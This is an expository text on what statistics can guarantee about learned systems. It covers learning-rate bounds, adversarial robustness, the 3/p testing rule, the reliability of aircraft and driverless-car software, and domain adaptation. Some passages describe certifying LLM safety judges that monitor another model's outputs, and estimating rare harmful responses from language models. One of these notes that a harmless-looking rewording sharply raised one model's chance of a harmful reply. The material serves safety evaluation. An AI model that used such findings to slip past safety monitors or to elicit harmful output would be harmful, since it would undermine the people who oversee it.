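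The target function may also be built in stages, each of which combines only a few quantities. Nagler and Langer proved that the hardest stage determines the rate, and that each stage can also benefit from low intrinsic dimension. If every stage is a smooth function of two quantities with s = 2, a tenfold cut in squared error takes about 32 times as much data, however many input measurements there are. A different notion of smoothness can help as much. For *spectral Barron functions*, whose total amount of rapid oscillation is limited, *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) gives a rate faster than n^(−1/2) in every dimension, so a tenfold cut takes less than 100 times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors.

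Many of these results concern the network that fits the data best, which ordinary training may not find. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) narrowed this gap in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* by proving that a randomly pruned network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, reaches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. It also avoids the curse of dimensionality when the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface. Anyone making a safety case would still have to show that the readings on the road, including unusual ones, lie near such a surface.

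### The price of resisting small changes

A stricter requirement is that the answer stay correct even when someone makes the most damaging small change to the input, such as altering every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that this can take far more data than ordinary accuracy. In their main example, each input has D coordinates, and each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre. If the clouds have a suitable spread, one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy, but when an attacker may shift every coordinate by a small fixed amount, the number of examples any learner needs grows roughly as √D. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, √D is about 55.

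One training example gives only a rough estimate of where the centres are. The learner's errors in thousands of coordinates mostly cancel out on an ordinary new input, but an attacker can push each coordinate in the direction that makes those errors add up. This case also shows that a benign distribution can require far less data than the worst case. Linear classifiers on 3,072 coordinates have a VC dimension of 3,073, yet here a single training example gives good accuracy on ordinary inputs.

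How much extra data robustness requires also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second case in which every coordinate is either −1 or 1, like a black-or-white pixel. Linear classifiers again need much more data to resist an attack. But if each coordinate is first rounded back to −1 or 1, which undoes the attacker's changes, one training example is enough.

Yair Carmon and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the extra examples needed for robustness in the two-cloud case don't have to be labelled. They also added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and raised accuracy under attack by more than 5 percentage points over the best earlier results. In the same year, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that a learner can achieve robustness for every class with a finite VC dimension, although it may have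 to return a predictor from outside the class. The number of examples in their guarantee can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, but this is an upper bound, so robust learning may need fewer.

### Why classical bounds fail for large networks

Classical upper bounds depend on the VC dimension or a similar measure of the whole class, and for large neural networks they are almost always *vacuous*, meaning they allow an error rate of 100% or close to it. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016) by training standard networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random labels. The networks reached zero training error but did no better than chance on new images, which with ten classes means a 90% error rate. With the correct labels, one of the same architectures classified more than 85% of new images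 correctly.

A bound on the gap between risk and training error that depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size is the same for correct and random labels. With random labels, the risk is 90 percentage points above the training error, so the bound must be at least that large for correct labels too. This makes the upper bound vacuous, but a network trained on correct labels could still err on only 1% of new images.

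Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that *uniform convergence*, the guarantee that sample error is close to risk for every predictor in a set at once, may fail even when the set is limited to predictors that training produces. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions from points on a slightly larger sphere around it. The network did well on new points. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified the moved points, even though they were statistically just like a fresh sample.

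A uniform guarantee has to cover this combination of network and sample, in which the sample error is close to 100% and the risk is close to zero. The guaranteed gap is therefore close to 1, even though the network works. This gap is harmless because the sample error overstates the risk, and critics of the result have raised this as an objection.

### Bounds from short descriptions

PAC-Bayes bounds treat the predictors in a class unequally. Before seeing the data, the engineer spreads a total weight of 1 over the predictors, and the bound is tighter for those that receive more. A simple way to do this is to write each predictor as a string of L bits and give it a weight of 2^(−L). For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor then satisfies

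risk ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof gives each predictor a share of the permitted failure probability δ in proportion to its weight. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so the chance that the bound fails for at least one predictor is at most δ. In the general form, the learner may return a new set of weights instead of one predictor, and a measure of how much the weights have changed replaces L ln 2. The bound remains valid even if the initial weights are a poor choice, but it is looser.

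In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first informative bounds for large language models. The bounds apply to predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in new documents from the same source as the training text. For a model the size of GPT-2, the upper bound on how often it picks the wrong token was still above 90%. A second paper that year treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point, which gave informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Those bounds apply only to new continuations of passages in the training text, not to new documents.

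A narrower task allows much tighter bounds. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) studied judges, which are language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They took five existing judges with up to 8 billion parameters, kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small add-on. Since the original judge does not depend on the new data, only the add-on counts towards L. Their most compact version, LoRA-GT, can describe the add-on for an 8-billion-parameter judge in 80 bits, with 64 for the weights and 16 for a scale that all the layers share.

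In the formula above, with 300,567 examples and δ = 0.05, an 80-bit description adds about 1 percentage point to the training error. Standard add-ons, made with a method called LoRA, took at least 800,000 bits on the same dataset, which adds about 96 points. With 792 examples, the size of the smallest dataset in the study, 80 bits add about 19 points. Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula and obtained informative bounds even on that dataset.

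On BeaverTails, the largest dataset, the certificates limited the compact judges' error rates to at most 17% to 23%, depending on the judge, with 95% confidence. For the judges with standard add-ons, the limit was 100%, which guarantees nothing. Yet the standard versions were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more accurate on test data, so choosing by certificate alone would have meant picking the less accurate judge.

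The certificates apply to prompt-response pairs drawn from the same distribution as the certification data. They also require the original judge to be independent of those data, which is hard to check when the dataset is public and the judge's developers may have trained on it. Any change to the monitored model, its system prompt, its sampling method or the mix of prompts it receives can alter the distribution, and Lamb and colleagues note that the certificate must then be recomputed.

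## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Bounds from learning theory usually have to cover every predictor that training might have produced. Engineers who already have a trained detector can avoid this by testing it on examples that were not used to train it. The bound from such a *held-out test* does not depend on the size of the network, but the test needs a great many examples to show that failures are very rare.

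### The 3/p rule

Suppose a detector fails on a new reading with probability p. If the test readings are independent and come from the conditions of use, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is about e^(−pn), as in the proof for finite hypothesis classes. A clean record is convincing if a detector this bad would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it, which requires

n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3/p.

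To claim with 95% confidence that a detector's failure rate is below one in a thousand, the engineers need about 3,000 readings without a failure. If there is one failure, they need about 4,700 readings in total, and if there are two, about 6,300. A detector must fail much less often than the claimed rate to pass reliably. One with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 readings without a failure, and one with a rate of one in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

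The rule is the PAC bound for a finite class with one member, so it applies only when the engineers test a single detector. If they test 1,000 versions on the same readings and release one that made no errors, they need about 9,900 readings. Even that may be too few if they used earlier test results to design later versions.

No analysis of passes and failures alone can reduce the 3/p trials required. A detector with a failure rate of p passes all n trials with probability e^(−pn), and any rule that accepts a flawless detector will also accept this one whenever it does. Engineers need other information to get by with fewer trials.

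### Software for aircraft and power plants

A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, officially not counting software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not extravagant. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or over 340,000 years for one unit.

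Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy of software that just met this target would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

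Programmers normally fix each fault they find, so the failure rate should fall during testing. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate this trend. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

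Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down in this way because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule this out only by running the software for another long period.

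They also calculated what a clean record implies for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion failure-free hours. Different ways of representing ignorance change the details, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that none can close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

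Testing can support more modest claims. British guidance for nuclear plants at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim that the software's failure rate is no worse than that.

### Test-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. They started from the 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. They then calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their failure rate is no higher than a benchmark, to estimate the rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate. The table gives these distances in miles, all at 95% confidence.

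| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

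A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion, though a larger fleet, such as Waymo's, would take less time. The figure of 275 million comes from the 3/p rule and assumes that nobody dies during the test. Answering the other two questions requires counting failures. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count.

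Smaller safety improvements take more driving to demonstrate. If driverless cars were 20% safer, a test of 5 billion miles would have a 50% chance of showing it, and the 11 billion miles in the table would give an 80% chance. If they were 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human rate as a known constant, when it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) adds that the human rate varies with many factors and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison.

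### Dependent trials and changing software

The 3/p rule applies to independent trials, and a large test may contain few of them. Suppose a detector is tested on 30 video clips of 100 frames each, or 3,000 frames. If it always gets either all of a clip's frames right or all of them wrong, the test has only 30 independent trials. Passing all of them supports a failure rate below about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support.

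Dependence is harder to spot when engineers do not know which trials belong together. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied a protection system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of dependent tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found that a record with no failures can even justify less confidence than a record with some. A plausible reason is that scattered failures are evidence against long runs of identical outcomes, whereas a record with no failures may be one such run.

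Koopman notes that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. RAND's hypothetical fleet drives 420,000 miles a week. If its maker updates the software weekly and counts only miles driven by the current version, a week without a death supports only a rate below about 710 deaths per 100 million miles, which is some 650 times the human rate. To count older miles, the maker needs an argument that the update did no harm.

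### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In a Bayesian analysis, they first state how likely they think each possible failure rate is, then update these probabilities with the test results. But when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns.

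*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial description of what an assessor believes before testing. She might say only that she is 80% confident the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

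A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most p, and the assessor has prior confidence θ that the rate is at most some lower value q. In the worst case, the rate is exactly q with probability θ and just above p otherwise. A good system with a rate below q would be more likely to produce a clean record, and a bad one with a rate far above p would be less likely to. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that the system meets the target is therefore at least

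θe^(−qn) / (θe^(−qn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Let p be the human death rate per mile and q a tenth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a vehicle's death rate is no higher than q needs about 76 million failure-free miles to become 95% confident that it is no higher than p. If she starts out 80% confident, she needs about 159 million miles, and if 50%, about 300 million, which is more than the 3/p rule requires. If she is 90% confident that the rate is no higher than p but cannot claim anything better, then q equals p and no number of failure-free miles raises her confidence.

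So most of the saving comes from the prior confidence, which needs evidence of its own. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible, provided that all the tests use the same version of the software. This confidence may come from a developer's past successes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n similar projects, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, but this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has verified all ten successes. In another of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe that figure before the test begins.

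For conventional software, assessors sometimes assign a probability to the program having no faults at all. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider this implausible for machine-learning models because their failures are too easy to find (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023).

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer extensions of the method. One carries evidence over from an earlier version of the software, assuming the update was an improvement. Another starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates, so early users bear some of the risk that the test could not rule out.

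### Accelerated testing and importance sampling

Running a test faster than real time fits more trials into each hour. Butler and Finelli found that this works well for slow systems. Software that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could be shown to meet their one-in-a-billion target after 1.32 years of accelerated testing. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so at the same processing speed its test would still take over a million years. Testers also have to determine the right answer for each input, which often takes longer than running the software.

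*Importance sampling* makes dangerous cases more common in testing and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the change. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and that a car fails to stop for 1% of these pedestrians. These failures happen on one trip in 10 million, so ordinary testing would take about 30 million failure-free trips to support a claim that the rate is no higher.

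A simulator could put such a pedestrian in every second trip and count each failure as 1/50,000 of a failure, since the event is now 50,000 times more common than on the road. In 10,000 simulated trips, the car would fail about 50 times, and the weighted estimate would typically be within about 28% of the true rate. However, any error in the figure of one trip in 100,000 produces the same percentage error in the estimate. The simulated pedestrians must also look and move like real ones, and the estimate excludes any hazard that the simulator leaves out, even a deadly one.

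With language models, researchers can calculate the weights exactly, because the model assigns a probability to every response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing why a single response to each request is a poor test. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model chose the most likely token at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, the model responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

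They then altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 harmless responses from ordinary sampling would only support the claim that the rate is below 0.6%.

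The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and each estimate applies to one exact wording. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand after a harmless-looking rewording. The researchers compared their estimates with only 10,000 ordinary responses, far too few to check the lower figure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using an altered model by repeatedly shifting sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in failure.

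### Near misses and forecasts from the tail

Engineers can also count milder events that happen more often. In the RAND figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, so a test of crash rates needs far fewer miles. Near misses, such as emergency braking, should be more common still. But estimating deaths from these events requires knowing how many of them occur per death, and a ratio measured on human drivers may not hold for software. If driverless cars had half as many crashes as human drivers, but each crash was three times as likely to kill, they would cause 50% more deaths.

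A numerical score of how close a system came to failing uses more of the information in each trial. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, scored each query by the probability P that a language model would respond to it with a given harmful behaviour. They converted this probability to a score s = −ln(−ln P). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores roughly follow a straight line,

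ln(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ as + b.

Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to forecast the highest score in a larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the queries in both came from the same distribution.

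Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identified two ways such a forecast can go wrong. The line may bend beyond the range of the test, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but a deployment of 10 billion will contain about a hundred. The other prompts may give no hint of them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and for all eleven the forecast underestimated the highest probability of a response beginning with an offensive word.

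Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that barely changed the model cut it by a factor of 3.2. The training requires scores from a deployment-sized set of tasks. The researchers tested it only on new tasks of the same kinds, so the method offers no assurance about kinds of input that nobody has collected.

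## Why training data cannot vouch for a different environment

The guarantees for training and testing described so far depend on examples that come from the conditions of use. They do not cover a hospital that buys software trained elsewhere. The developers have labelled examples from a *source* distribution, where they collected their data, but at best unlabelled examples from the *target* distribution, where the software will be used. Researchers in *domain adaptation* study what a learner can achieve with such data.

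### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose a program uses one sign, an irregular border, to detect cancer in photographs of skin lesions. Its developers collected photographs of 1,000 lesions from family doctors. Of the 100 cancers, 90 had irregular borders, and so did 90 of the 900 harmless lesions. The program flags every lesion with an irregular border, so it misses 10 cancers and raises 90 false alarms, an error rate of 10%.

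At a hospital clinic, half the lesions have irregular borders, compared with 18% in the training data. The program's error rate there depends on what caused the difference.

| Per 1,000 lesions | Family doctors | Clinic, covariate shift | Clinic, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 180 | 500 | 500 |
| Cancers among these | 90 | 250 | 450 |
| Smooth border | 820 | 500 | 500 |
| Cancers among these | 10 | 6 | 50 |
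| Error rate of the program | 10% | 25.6% | 10% |

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. This would happen if family doctors chose whom to refer by looking at the lesion's border. A lesion with an irregular border would still be cancer half the time.

Under *label shift*, the proportion of each class changes, but the examples within each class look the same as before. This would happen if doctors referred patients because of a separate test for cancer. Half of the clinic's patients would then have cancer, but 90% of those cancers would have irregular borders, as in the training data.

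Under *concept shift*, the same lesion has a different probability of counting as cancer, perhaps because the clinic's pathologists use different criteria to diagnose it. Label shift also changes this probability, here from 50% to 90% for irregular lesions, but that change is fully determined by the new share of cancers. Under concept shift, the share of cancers doesn't determine the change, and the probability can change even when the photographs look the same as before.

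### Two indistinguishable worlds

Suppose none of the training photographs show dark skin, but 30% of the clinic's do. The clinic's lesions on dark skin could all be cancerous or all be harmless. The labelled training photographs and the unlabelled clinic photographs would be identical in both cases, so a learner would return the same predictor.

If this predictor flags a share q of the lesions on dark skin, it errs on 1 − q of them in the first world and q in the second. Its two error rates over all the clinic's patients therefore sum to at least 30%, so one of them must be at least 15%. More photographs from the family doctors or a larger network would not help. The example uses extreme diagnoses only for simplicity, since any set of diagnoses and its exact opposite would give the same result.

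Real training data often include a few examples from such a region. Suppose dark skin appears in 1% of the training photographs and 30% of the clinic's, and that lesions on dark skin come in 1,000 equally common kinds with unrelated diagnoses. A training set of 10,000 photographs has about 100 of these lesions, so it lacks at least about 900 of the kinds. As in the no-free-lunch proof, for some set of diagnoses the learner gets half of the missing kinds wrong on average. These mistakes affect about 0.45% of the family doctors' patients but 13.5% of the clinic's. They would barely raise the error rate measured on fresh photographs from the family doctors.

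If the kinds resemble one another, 100 examples may be plenty. Under covariate shift, if no photograph is more than 30 times as common at the clinic as in the training data, the error rate at the clinic is at most 30 times the source error rate. A source error rate of 0.1% then guarantees an error rate of at most 3% at the clinic.

### A bound with an unmeasurable term

The best-known guarantee for domain adaptation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every predictor in a hypothesis class,

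target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The divergence d compares the inputs in the two environments. Two predictors may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between those rates for any pair in the class. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, call the trained predictor h and the best shared predictor h\*. On the target, h can err only where h\* errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs. Adding these error rates and ½d gives the bound.

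Engineers can estimate the source error from labelled source data and the divergence d from unlabelled inputs. Roughly, they estimate d by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the larger d is. This works for any class with a finite VC dimension but can take a great deal of data. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound's allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is about 68 percentage points with a million unlabelled photographs from each environment, and about 8 with 100 million from each.

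Nobody can estimate λ without target labels, because it includes an error rate on the target. If λ is large, no predictor in the class works well in both environments, and this may not be detectable from the unlabelled data. Most of the adaptation bounds that Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) list in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* have the same problem.

The bound can also be much too pessimistic. Suppose dark skin rises from 1% of the source photographs to 30% of the target photographs, and the class contains two predictors that disagree on exactly the photographs of dark skin. Then ½d is at least 29 points, and the bound for a program with a 2% source error is at least 31%, even if the program works equally well on all skin.

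In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) removed some of this slack by changing the learner's goal. For every predictor f in the class, the learner's predictor should disagree with f on the target inputs no more often than f errs on the training data. The learner can check this without target labels. If there is no shift and the best predictor in the class errs on 5% of cases, the standard approach guarantees an error of at most 15% and the new one at most 10%, apart from sampling error. The new bound still contains λ.

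### Which assumptions are not enough

The 2010 bound applies to plain training on source data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a learner that also uses unlabelled target data could rely on a weaker assumption. It considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence d and a small λ. A small d and a small λ are together enough, even for plain training, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them. With covariate shift and only one of the other two, there are source and target inputs for which every learner fails on some labelling, however large its samples. On that labelling, its error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

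The counterexample for a small divergence uses 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled "harmless", and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. The hypothesis class consists of thresholds, which give one answer below a certain point and the other above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them. Any interval holds almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so ½d is at most 0.2 percentage points.

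Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both environments. The learner would receive the same data whether the even points were all cancers or all harmless, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. If the even points are all cancers, λ is 99.8%, so the bound does not rule out this failure.

Photographs resemble the points in this example because two photographs are hardly ever identical. Covariate shift alone implies no relationship between the diagnoses for similar photographs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. Assuming that neighbouring inputs usually have the same label would rule out the case in which all the even points are cancers.

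The counterexample for a small λ is closer to the dark-skin case. The target occupies a short stretch of the line that contains only a small share of the source. Mistakes in that stretch add little to the source error, so some threshold does well in both environments whichever labels are correct there, but the learner cannot identify it.

Adaptation may require many examples even under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner report in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if a small class contains a perfect predictor for the target. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, and the number of labelled source examples needed depends only on the VC dimension in the usual way.

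### Estimating accuracy without new labels

The clinic may not want to retrain the program, only to know how accurate it will be there. This is just as hard. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs is not enough to determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. Some assumption about the shift must also fix the probability of each answer for every target input. Anyone who knows those probabilities can also work out the best possible predictor.

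So no estimation method works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues give an example with two overlapping clusters in which any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift. Likewise, in the table above, the clinic sees 500 irregular lesions per thousand in both cases, but the program's error rate is 25.6% in one and 10% in the other.

If the clinic knows that only the share of cancers has changed, it can calculate the error rate. The program flags 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions, so if a share π of patients have cancer, it flags 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of all patients. Setting this equal to the observed 50% gives π = 0.5, and therefore an error rate of 10%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends the calculation to several groups of patients whose cancer rates change by different amounts.

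A few labels could indicate which column of the table applies. Among 20 irregular lesions at the clinic, biopsies should find about 10 cancers under covariate shift and 18 under label shift. The clinic could conclude that label shift has occurred if it finds at least 15 cancers, and covariate shift otherwise. It would then be wrong about 2% of the time under covariate shift and 1% under label shift. The test assumes that one of these two explanations is correct.

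Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating accuracy, called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a classifier errs on 8% of held-out source images, the method finds the confidence level that 8% of those images fall below. If 20% of the target images fall below the same level, the estimated target error is 20%. On a range of image and language benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. As the researchers acknowledge, their theorem implies that the method must fail for some shifts, and a user with no target labels cannot tell whether the current shift is one of them.

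The same obstacle applies to a stricter guarantee, that a predictor's set of possible answers will include the right one at a stated rate for each class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, if inputs and labels can shift together without restriction, no method can meet this guarantee with useful sets unless it has labels from the target environment. The proof uses a pair of indistinguishable target environments.

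### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift, a learner can correct for the changed mix of inputs by giving more weight to the kinds of training examples that are more common in the target environment. If dark skin appears in 1% of the training photographs and 30% of the clinic's, each training photograph of dark skin counts 30 times and every other one about 0.7 times. The weighted error rate then estimates the error rate at the clinic.

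This requires every kind of input in the target to also occur in the source, which *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls a "rather strong" assumption. It also wastes data. With these weights, an estimate from 10,000 training photographs is only as precise as one from about 1,050 labelled photographs from the clinic. If only 0.01% of the training photographs showed dark skin, a set of 10,000 would contain about one, and it would carry around 30% of the total weight.

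Another example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues shows that reweighting can also make a good predictor useless. Suppose each lesion has a measurement between 0 and 1, and the source lesions are spread evenly over this range. Those below 0.7 are cancers, those from 0.7 to 0.9 are harmless, and those above 0.9 are cancers. Each predictor in the class answers "cancer" below some threshold and "harmless" above it. Training without reweighting puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top 10% of the source lesions.

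If the clinic sees only lesions above 0.9, and these are cancers there too, plain training gets every one of them wrong. Reweighting concentrates on that range, moves the threshold to 1 and gets them all right. But if concept shift has made these lesions harmless at the clinic, the results are reversed, even though the learner receives the same data. Stavropoulos describes the more general risk that reweighting can make the source look more like the target while increasing λ by an arbitrary amount.

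### Invariance and causal assumptions

Other methods look for features that have the same distribution in both environments and still predict the source labels. This makes the source error and the divergence small, but λ may be large for the new features. For example, if cancers and harmless lesions are equally common, a network could give the clinic's cancers the same features as the family doctors' harmless lesions, and vice versa. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which such a method achieves the best possible objective value but has arbitrarily bad target error.

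Causal knowledge can help choose which features to trust. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. Skin tone differs between the source and target populations, which changes how one symptom looks. If the causes lead to cancer in the same way in both populations, a predictor that uses only the causes carries over. A predictor that adds the other symptom also carries over, and is probably more accurate, but only if that symptom has not changed.

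A predictor restricted to stable features may be weak. Kostin and colleagues report that plain training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks, partly for this reason and partly because the source data usually do not reveal which features are stable. Labelled examples from the target can help choose between candidate sets of features. For linear regression, the researchers proved that choosing reliably between two candidates whose target risks differ by Δ requires on the order of 1/Δ labelled target examples, even with unlimited source data. For a difference of 0.01, their method needs on the order of 100 examples, whereas ordinary cross-validation may need about 10,000. Large shifts tend to produce large differences in risk, so causal knowledge is most useful when the environments differ a lot.

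All of this assumes that the source and target share the process that produces the labels. If that process may differ, the source data provide no information about the target labels without further assumptions, as *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains. Data from many environments can partly make up for this. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves that a learner can work out how the target is labelled from unlabelled target data if there are enough source environments and all the environments, including the target, vary along a few common dimensions. Data from many hospitals could therefore support a prediction about a new hospital, but only if the new hospital differs from the others in the same ways they differ from one another.

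### Certificates for a declared shift

A developer can also state in advance how large a shift the software should tolerate. A common measure is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the source inputs to turn them into the target inputs. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, start from a standard result about this distance. If the probability of an error changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the Wasserstein distance is at most ρ, then

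target error ≤ source error + ρL.

With a source error of 2%, ρ = 0.2 and L = 0.5, the target error is at most 12%.

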